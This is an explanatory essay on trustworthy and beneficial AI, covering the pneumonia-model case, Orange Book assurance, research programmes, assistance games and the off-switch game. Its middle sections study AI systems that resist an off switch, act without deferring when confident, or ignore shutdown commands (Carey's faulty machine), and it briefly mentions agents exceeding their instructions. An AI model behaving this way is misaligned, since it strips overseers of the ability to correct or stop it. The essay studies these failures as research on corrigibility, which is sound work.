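# Trust and Trustworthy AI: What Beneficial-AI and Trusted-System Programmes Aim to Achieve

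## The gap between performance and understanding, and the programmes meant to close it

Governments, companies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to depend on. Beneficial AI, a related research agenda that took its name from a 2015 open letter, seeks capable machines whose goals serve people. Both respond to the problem that many AI systems work well, yet nobody, including the engineers who built them, can fully explain how they reach a given answer. A hospital or an army considering such a system often has little besides its past results to judge it by.

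The difficulty starts with how engineers build these systems. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A program for sorting pneumonia patients might contain a line that adds ten points of risk for anyone with asthma, and a doctor who disagreed could find that line, challenge it and get it changed. A trained model has no such line because its behaviour comes from a training procedure. Engineers give the procedure a large set of past cases with known outcomes, and it adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs closely fit those outcomes. Saying that a model has "learned" something is shorthand for this adjustment.

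Some models are still easy to read. In logistic regression, each fact about the patient has a single weight. The model multiplies each fact by its weight, adds the results into a score s, and turns the score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means a risk of 50 per cent, and a score of −2.2 a risk of about 10 per cent. If the weight on asthma is negative, anyone who looks at it can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A neural network computes many such sums in layers, and applies a further function to each layer's results before passing them to the next. The entry for asthma is multiplied by many weights, and its effect mixes with those of age, blood pressure and everything else. Engineers can print out all the weights and still not know what the network does with asthma.

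### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which this gap mattered. Several institutions wanted to know whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and keep people who did not need a hospital out of one, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

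Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, its lead was only about 0.02.

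The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. It was less accurate, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to watch their breathing and seek help early. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

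The treatment was missing from the data. One of the project's datasets records 46 facts about each of its 14,199 patients, including asthma, wheezing and admission through the emergency room, but not intensive care. If the data include asthma and survival but not the treatment that came between them, a training procedure will connect the two directly.

Measuring accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. The researchers trained on 9,847 people from that dataset and tested on the remaining 4,352, and in both groups the people with asthma had received the usual aggressive care. That care lowered their risk, so a model that rated them as low-risk scored better on the test. The harm would have begun only when a hospital acted on the score and sent them home without that care, so it could not be detected by testing on records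 from the old practice.

Caruana also concludes from this that whether a model is correct depends on what people will use it for. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should use the asthma pattern because it improves the forecasts, but the same pattern is wrong for deciding whom to admit. An accuracy figure does not show which uses a model is suitable for.

The researchers did not put the network into use, although they could have repaired the asthma problem by, for example, retraining it without the asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they decided against it because they could not know what else might need repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive care, leading the network to rate pregnancy as protective. They used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing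 the weight.

There is a gap in this story: nobody ever saw the asthma rule inside the network. The team inferred it, reasonably enough, from the fact that simpler methods found it in the same data. Later work makes the inference stronger. Caruana and colleagues went back to the old data with a type of model that people can read although it is nearly as flexible as the opaque ones. It has the form

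g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a score, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one fact about the patient, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of facts. A doctor can look at each curve separately and redraw it. This model reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849), two methods that are hard to read. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for similar reasons. The project of the 1990s had noticed neither. The curve for heart rate had an odd flat stretch, which turned out to cover a range, from 40 to 120 beats a minute, in which the records held no measurements at all: somebody had entered every normal value as zero.

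So the fear of further hidden patterns was justified, and on this dataset the readable model was no less accurate. It would be rash to generalise from that. The same researchers applied their method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 facts per patient, and the resulting model had more than 4,000 terms. They explained it through three patients, showing only the six terms that mattered most for each. A language model has billions of weights, and these don't correspond to a list of facts about a patient.

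### Performance, trust and assurance

The pneumonia case separates several things that everyday speech runs together. Performance is how well a system does a task, as measured by its results, and the network had plenty of it. Understanding is people's knowledge of how the system produces those results, and it has to be good enough to predict when the system will fail. The team lacked that. (Whether a machine has its own grasp of medicine is a different matter, on which nothing here depends.)

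Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about it. A doctor who sends a patient home because hospital rules oblige her to follow a system's score relies on it, even if she thinks it is worthless. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects them to go well. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a system, or the people and institutions behind it, deserve trust. People can trust a model that does not deserve it or leave a sound one unused because they do not trust it. A hospital should want appropriate reliance, in which doctors follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

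Assurance is the work of producing evidence and argument that a system has a stated property. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson uses the word for the result of that work, an estimate of how likely it is that a system "will not fail in a particular way". Assurance always concerns a named failure, so evidence that a model ranks patients well is not evidence that it will be safe as a gatekeeper. Anderson says the estimate can draw on how the system was developed, the people who build it, failure rates, bug reports and even insurance claims.

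Computer security adds a distinction between trusted and trustworthy components. A component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, the short statement of what the system must protect, and trustworthy if it will not fail. A doctor is a trusted holder of her patients' records because she could leak them, while an honest stranger who never sees the records is not trusted. Calling a component trusted is closer to a warning than to praise, since it marks where engineers need evidence. If a hospital had let the pneumonia network decide admissions, the network would have immediately become a trusted component, whether or not there were grounds for trusting it.

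### The Orange Book

The first large attempt to grade such grounds came from the US military. By the late 1960s the armed forces wanted to run classified work on computers that many people used at once, including some without a security clearance. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), an expert task force that met from 1967 to 1969 concluded that the technology of the time could not do this safely. After years of research on secure operating systems, the Pentagon decided to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them instead of building such systems itself. These criteria were the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. *The Rainbow Books*, from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the book's first publication to 15 August 1983 and its adoption as a military standard to December 1985.

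The Department of Defense's standard (1985) divided its requirements into two kinds. Feature requirements concern what a system does, such as checking passwords or keeping a log, while assurance requirements concern the grounds for believing that those features are present and work as intended. The standard graded systems in classes from D, for those that failed to qualify for a higher class, up to A1. The table condenses the summary of the classes in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) and the standard's remarks on evidence.

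| Class | What the system does | Main evidence behind the grade |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Keeps users apart and lets them restrict access to their data | Testing |
| C2 | Adds logins, audit records and accountability of each user | Testing |
| B1 | Adds secrecy labels on data and access rules that users cannot waive | Testing, removal of the flaws found, an informal statement of the security policy |
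| B2 | Extends those rules to the whole system and deals with hidden channels for leaks | A formal model of the policy, and a design that permits fuller testing and review |
| B3 | Checks every access, with a tamperproof core | A core small enough for analysis and tests |
| A1 | The same as B3 | Formal specification and verification of the design |

The top two grades on the scale, B3 and A1, covered systems with the same functions. A1 ranked higher only because its makers had derived better evidence that the design was right, so the standard in effect graded understanding separately from function. A grade described a product in isolation, and the Department of Defense still required a responsible official to approve the product for each particular setting. The pneumonia model's two possible users, the insurer and the hospital, later showed why the setting matters.

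The Orange Book did not go well as a policy. Manufacturers were expected to start at C2 and move up, but Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above, compared with twelve completed evaluations at C2. Few customers wanted the higher grades. The government settled for C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and the number of C2 evaluations rose. Evaluators and manufacturers disagreed over what terms like "named objects" covered. Manufacturers hired staff to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers did not use. The National Research Council also complained that the scheme dealt mostly with keeping information secret and gave no credit for protection beyond the listed requirements.

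The most damaging evidence came in the late 1990s, when independent researchers began to look for flaws in commercial products and evaluated products held up no better than the rest. Lipner's criticism is informed by his own involvement, since he reviewed the Orange Book before publication. But it applies mainly to the lower grades, because too few systems reached the top of the scale to show much about whether formal evidence of the A1 kind would have held up. By the end of the decade an international scheme, the Common Criteria, had replaced the American one.

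### The AI programmes and their aims

AI programmes have adopted the vocabulary of trusted systems, but usually use it more loosely, with "trusted" meaning fit for people to rely on. The longest series of these programmes comes from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative research for the armed forces. It drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for the programme's software. The stated goal was to help end users better understand, trust and manage AI systems. One part developed models and interfaces that produce explanations, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluations covered data analysis and autonomous systems.

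Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a DARPA slide presentation, expressed the need for explanation as a user's questions about a machine: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, and when the user can trust it. These are requests for understanding, but the programme measured more than understanding. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, report that the teams assessed whether explanations improved user understanding, user trust and task performance. One of these can improve without the others. For example, an explanation that made doctors more comfortable with the pneumonia network without showing them the asthma pattern would have counted as a gain in trust while putting patients in danger.

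DARPA's later programmes moved away from the user's state of mind. Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, dealt with vehicles and other physical machines whose controls include a trained component. Its researchers sought safety evidence that engineers could gather during design and update while the machine was running. In the Moment, from 2022, addressed medical triage on the battlefield and after disasters, where experienced doctors disagree and there is no established right answer. It aimed to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match the way a particular trusted person decides, and whether people would then hand decisions over to it. AI Quantified, launched in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do.

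European and civilian programmes had other origins. The UK's public research funder put £33 million into Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which began in 2020 and brought lawyers and social scientists together with engineers. Its hub aimed for systems that were trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice. France's Confiance.ai had about €45 million from 2021 to 2024. It brought research institutes together with large manufacturers such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, and produced engineering methods and software tools for putting AI into critical products. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and National Institute of Standards and Technology gave $20 million to TRAILS, an institute led by the University of Maryland. Its distinctive idea is that the communities affected by AI should take part in designing it.

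These programmes mix three aims. The first, most visible in TRAILS and the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, is to protect people from harm, especially those who have no say in whether a system is used on them. The second is to speed adoption. Gunning's slides describe AI's benefits as tremendous and its opacity as a limit on its effectiveness, which is an argument for using explanations to get machines into use. The third is dependability in critical settings, such as an aircraft or a field hospital, where a system must keep to its specification. This is the central aim of Assured Autonomy and of much of Confiance.ai.

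A single piece of work can serve all of these aims, and programme managers have good reason to present it that way, but each aim has its own measure of success. A programme for adoption succeeds when more people use the system, while a programme for protection may succeed when a system is not deployed, as happened with the pneumonia network. Dependability is relative to a specification, and a weapon can meet its specification without protecting the people it hits. These aims were also mixed before AI. The Pentagon's computer security centre had to guard secrets, and its charter also required it to encourage the widespread availability of trusted products. When customers did not want the strict grades, strictness gave way to availability.

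### What researchers mean by trustworthiness

Academic work shows a similar spread. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. They found 241 papers by searching the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness", and kept 43 after screening. The screening excluded, among others, papers that called for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it.

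Those 43 papers fall into seven groups by how they understand trustworthiness. Some focus on transparency, some on audits and benchmarks, some on fairness and other ethical qualities, and some on institutions and regulation. Others study people's tendency to treat machines as persons, and others use a model from organisational research that defines a trustworthy party as one with ability, benevolence and integrity. A small group ties trustworthiness to justified reliance on a system that works. Mehrotra and colleagues see a conflict between this last view and the focus on transparency, because if demonstrated reliability is enough, an opaque system can be trustworthy. The pneumonia case is evidence against that position, at least where the demonstration consists of tests on past records.

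The reviewers also compared the papers with a vocabulary of trustworthiness from the International Organization for Standardization. Transparency appears in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in three each. These counts depend on the choice of conferences and do not represent the whole field, since engineers who study reliability mostly publish elsewhere. In 34 of the 43 papers, the reviewers found no explicit verification or validation, that is, no check, by examination or in real use, that a system has the qualities claimed for it. This finding is harder to attribute to the choice of conferences. Of the nine papers that did include a check, five used surveys.

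Mehrotra and colleagues connect this to a confusion between trust and trustworthiness. Many of the studies collect people's ratings of a system, or count how often people agree with its answers, and treat the result as a measure of the system itself. These ratings measure trust and agreement measures reliance, and either could have been high for a network that would have sent asthmatic patients home.

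## Beneficial AI and machines that must learn what people want

Researchers on beneficial AI study how a machine could come to have goals that suit the people it affects, because a machine with the wrong goal does more harm the better it performs. Engineers who assure a system, by contrast, usually take its purpose as given and look for evidence that the system serves it.

### The open letter and the research priorities

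The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, circulated the agenda's founding letter in January 2015. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The count on the letter's own page, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has since passed 11,000. Signatories include the founders of DeepMind, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and people outside the field such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

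The signatories argued that investment in AI would grow because even small improvements in performance had become worth large sums of money. But most research had dealt with techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning that a capable system reaches its goal, whatever the goal is. The signatories wanted research on making systems robust and beneficial as well as capable, and they set this standard: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

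Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article with the same title as the letter, set out the research in detail. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The article covers economics, law and ethics too, but its best-known part divides the technical work into four areas, each with its own question:

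- Verification: did I build the system right? Engineers try to prove that it satisfies stated formal requirements.
- Validity: did I build the right system? One that meets its requirements may still do things that nobody wanted.
- Security: can unauthorised people manipulate the system?
- Control: if I built the system wrong, can I still fix it once it is running?

The difference between verification and validity matters most for this agenda. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is sound, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ poorly states what people wanted. The article's example is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement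 should have concerned the state of the floor. The pneumonia network had this kind of validity problem in deciding whom to admit.

Russell and colleagues admit that nobody can verify the specification, since there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. The letter's signatories also did not say who "we" are, or whether "what we want" means what we ask for, what we would ask for if we knew more, or what is good for us. They did not distinguish doing what people want from benefiting society, although a system that targets advertisements at gamblers may do what its owner wants without benefiting society. This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures from people who disagreed about much else in AI.

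Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it announced grants totalling about $7 million for 37 research teams. In January 2017 it brought more than 100 researchers and others to a conference at Asilomar in California. The conference produced 23 principles, which about 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 4,000 other people signed. The first is that research should aim at beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence, and a later one is that highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that align with human values. The principles do not explain how a machine would acquire such goals. Much of the work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell and other academics founded at Berkeley in 2016, addresses that question.

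### A machine that does not know its goal

Russell's proposal starts from a criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. The machine has no reason to take into account anything they leave out of the objective. It also has a reason to stay switched on, even without an instinct for self-preservation. For example, a robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to resist its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

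He changes the design in three ways. First, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, so it has no other objective, such as fetching coffee or surviving, that could compete with them. Second, the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and holds a probability distribution over many possible objectives. Third, it updates those probabilities using evidence from human behaviour, including what people choose, say, correct and switch off.

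Uncertainty about its objective affects a machine's behaviour only when the machine can learn from people before it commits to a course of action. If it can never learn more, it may as well pursue the average of the possible objectives, and it will then behave exactly like a machine with a fixed objective.

The formal version is the assistance game, which its inventors at Berkeley called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an objective from behaviour.) Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a definition. A human H and an assistant R act in the same environment. At each step t the environment is in a state sₜ, the human takes an action aₜᴴ and the assistant an action aₜᴿ, and both receive the same reward R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while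 the assistant has only a prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, and the history of what has happened so far. A pair of strategies is good to the degree that it achieves a high value of

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where E is the average over everything uncertain and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since the two players share the reward, the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the human. It can gain by watching or asking, and the human can gain by acting in ways that are easy to interpret.

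### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the proposal to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, and it does not know U. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, the robot's incentive to defer is

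Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

that is, the average result of deferring minus the better of the other two options.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to the human yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

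The result depends on the link between the human's choice and the value of the action. If the human tossed a coin, the robot would carry out the action half the time regardless of its value, and deferring would yield −1, which is worse than switching off. Being switched off would then give the robot no information about the action's value.

Real people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the human errs one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring now has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. But if the robot is more confident and gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting at once yields 8.5 and deferring to the same human yields 7.4, so the robot acts without asking.

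| Probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 5 | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 5 | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs and this error rate, the robot defers if it puts the probability that the action is good between one third and eight ninths. Below that range it switches itself off, and above that range it acts without deferring. At a probability of 0.95, it would still defer to a human who erred less than about one time in ten.

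A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake and who allows an action of value U with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, this human wrongly stops the good action about 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 2 per cent of the time. The confident robot would get about 8.35 by deferring, so it still prefers to act. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

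So the robot defers only when the value of what it could learn from the human outweighs the harm from the human's mistakes. If the probability of 0.95 is accurate, the human is better off on average when the robot does not ask. But the calculation doesn't check that probability, so the robot also acts without asking when it is confident and mistaken, which is when people most need the off switch. If the true probability is 0.6, the robot still acts, and the human loses 2 on average, whereas deferring would have gained 3.2.

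### Wrong models and changing preferences

Carey (2017) builds his objection on this point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In one of his games, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The programmers usually give the machine the right formula for these values, but one time in ten they make a sign error that turns the −50 into +54 in the machine's calculation. The faulty machine then takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can gain the human more than 2, the human should not play at all. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine can interpret the command correctly and still calculate that continuing is worth more.

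Carey then tries some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This yields 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. The repair fails if the machine can take a route on which the command is unavailable. A large reward for shutting down makes even sound machines shut down. A reward equal to what the machine expects from carrying on stops working once the machine can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for example by reusing the button's parts.

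One reply is that the theorem holds under its assumptions, and that Carey's machine has too little uncertainty. If it gave some probability to a sign error in its own formula, it would again have reason to follow the human's orders. Carey answers that no computer can reason over every possible world and every possible value function, so designers will have to use approximations, which may contain the kind of mistakes the off switch is meant to catch. He wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. He also thinks the assistance-game framework could probably describe such a system. So he objects to relying on uncertainty as the only safeguard, and he seems to me plainly right.

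In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to making human preferences the target of alignment. To infer preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how people choose. In the usual model, people maximise a single quantity with some random error. Real errors are systematic. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Behaviour alone also can't separate errors from preferences. A man who keeps losing at chess may be playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that favouring the simpler explanation does not settle such cases.

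Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are basic. People work out what they prefer from reasons and values, sometimes cannot rank two options, and change their minds. If a machine serves a person's current preferences, its easiest course may be to shift them towards something it can satisfy. One reply is to aim at the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. This deals with ignorance, but not with cases where someone has changed through addiction or has deliberately taken up a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a machine with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks like travel planning, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

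The off-switch game also has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this player could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race, but the human race does not have one set of preferences. If an action is worth +10 to a hospital's manager and −20 to a patient, and the machine knows both numbers exactly, it has nothing to learn by asking, and the answer depends on whom it asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against resolving such conflicts by adding up everyone's preferences, because nobody could compute the best action for the total, people would have reason to misreport what they want, and the total may not reflect anyone's welfare. They propose that the people concerned negotiate standards for each kind of system. This is more realistic than a single sum, though the negotiators would still have the hard task of reconciling what different people want.

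### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues moved to the computer game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. They build in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid where each position can hold one of ten block types, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

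A standard training method, which adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly from the rewards, failed. Early in training, the assistant mostly guessed wrong and lost points, so it ended up building almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

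Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position, what the human will do next, which assistant actions look promising and how much reward is still to come. A search procedure uses these estimates to simulate what could happen next before the assistant acts.

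The method also needs a simulated human to train with. Simulated players that simply maximised their reward were poor stand-ins because they had built about 80 per cent of a house after three minutes, while real people had built 25 per cent. The best stand-in combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. It needed 245 block actions per house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained by imitating a human expert, as in the early stage of training a chatbot, saved the stand-in only about four actions and built 3 per cent of the house.

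Sixteen people then built houses under each condition. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced ones. These results are good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated goal from behaviour. The experiment did not test Carey's objection, because the training and test houses came from the same collection and the reward formula was correct. It also did not include the full method companies use to train chatbots on human ratings, which is hard to apply in this setting.

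Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which chat messages are the actions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built a similar system, REVOIR, without extra training (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). REVOIR uses a language model to list possible readings of a request and weigh them against the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. It asks only if the expected gain outweighs the burden on the user. The off-switch game uses the same comparison but doesn't count the burden of asking.

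In a benchmark of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent while asking roughly five times as many questions. Language models played all the users, so these figures are weak evidence of how real people would respond. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who was lead author on the critique of preferences, also co-wrote the REVOIR paper, which is consistent with the view that learned rewards are acceptable for bounded tasks.

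In the same experiments, ordinary models asked fewer questions when given more computation for reasoning, apparently because they used it to improve an answer to their first reading of the request. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.4 family models settled on a reading of the task after one to three turns, and Qwen3.5 models after six to eight. The largest Qwen3.5 model was confidently right more often than a small one, but on a set of computer-terminal tasks it was also confidently wrong more often, in 17.9 per cent of cases compared with 4.8. The off-switch calculation gives no protection when a model is confident in a wrong reading.

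*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a computer can solve exactly, because the human picks actions that reveal the goal and the robot interprets them as deliberate signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both sides to learn over repeated rounds, in which the human rarely changes strategy and the assistant adapts.

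A rival approach avoids the problem of inferring the user's hidden goal from behaviour. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), researchers trained a coding assistant to increase the influence of the user's actions on what happens next. With a small model trained this way, programs passed their tests on the first attempt more than twice as often as with the strongest alternative, and programmers in a user study preferred the new assistant. However, the approach does not account for third parties, who may have good reason not to want the user empowered.

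### What developers do instead

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have not adopted assistance games as their main method. They train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it with examples and ratings of its answers. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that raters can be fooled, so training may reward answers that only look helpful. They also argue that rating one answer at a time gives a model little incentive to ask users what they meant.

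As of 2026, leading developers also train their models to follow written statements of intended behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, published since 2024, ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on the model, and those above the user's. Anthropic first published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one that relies more on explained values and judgement than on rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for such training, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the company then trains it on the revisions.

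These documents are closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal than to Russell's, because they describe a good assistant, including what it should refuse, rather than leaving the whole aim to be inferred from behaviour. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, whereas here the companies write them. The 2015 letter left open who "we" are, and each company provisionally answers that question by setting an order of authority.

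Deference also has a different basis in Anthropic's constitution than in the off-switch game, where the machine defers only while it is uncertain. The constitution gives support for human oversight priority over the model's other values, and explains this as insurance against flaws in training. This is close to Carey's reasoning, since the safeguard has to work when the machine's values are wrong and its confidence is high. But Carey wanted a small module that engineers could verify, whereas a priority instilled by training is spread through the same billions of weights as everything else. Training a model to follow a document does not ensure that it will, as shown by the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. But because the document is public, people outside the company can compare the model's behaviour with what its makers intended.

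## What would justify trust in an automated decision

A published statement of how a model should behave lets outsiders check whether the model follows it, but gives a nurse little help in deciding whether to accept a particular result. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks its emergency patients by urgency. The tool uses each patient's age, symptoms and vital signs to calculate the probability that they will need intensive care within a day, and staff see the patients with the highest probabilities first. If a ranking is wrong, someone near the bottom of the list may get worse in the waiting room. Researchers disagree about what it would mean for nurses and patients to trust this tool, and about what would justify that trust.

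### Three accounts of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposed defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Such trust requires more than the ability to predict what the other party will do. An employee whose manager always punishes the bearer of bad news can predict the manager's reaction, and so says nothing.

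How much people trust someone depends partly on how trusting they are in general, and partly on how much ability, benevolence and integrity they see in that person. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is a wish to do the truster good that goes beyond profit, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster accepts. A junior colleague would take a risk in confessing mistakes to a mentor who was skilled and honest but felt no attachment to them.

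The nurse can judge the tool's ability by how well it ranks patients. Benevolence and integrity are harder to look for in software. Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition of trust to parties that one perceives as acting with a will of their own, so a nurse who sees the tool as a calculator does not trust it in their sense.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its users to understand fully, because it then partly substitutes for understanding. Users' beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and trust shapes their intention to use it. That intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, a nurse might trust an automated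 tool but ignore it on a busy night because she has no time to enter the data.

People misuse a machine when they rely on it beyond its capabilities, and disuse it when they reject capabilities it has. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. It should also be specific to the task and the conditions. In the hospital, a nurse might trust the tool with chest pain but not with infants, and trust it less on a night when blood results arrive late.

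Lee and See adapt the three personal qualities to machines as performance, process and purpose.

| Quality in a person | Counterpart in a machine | Question about the hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does, and how reliably | Do the patients it ranks highest turn out to be the sickest? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its method suits the situation | Does it rank by signs of illness, or by something that merely accompanied illness in old records? |
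| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people use it for that | Did its makers design it to find urgent cases or to shorten average waits? |

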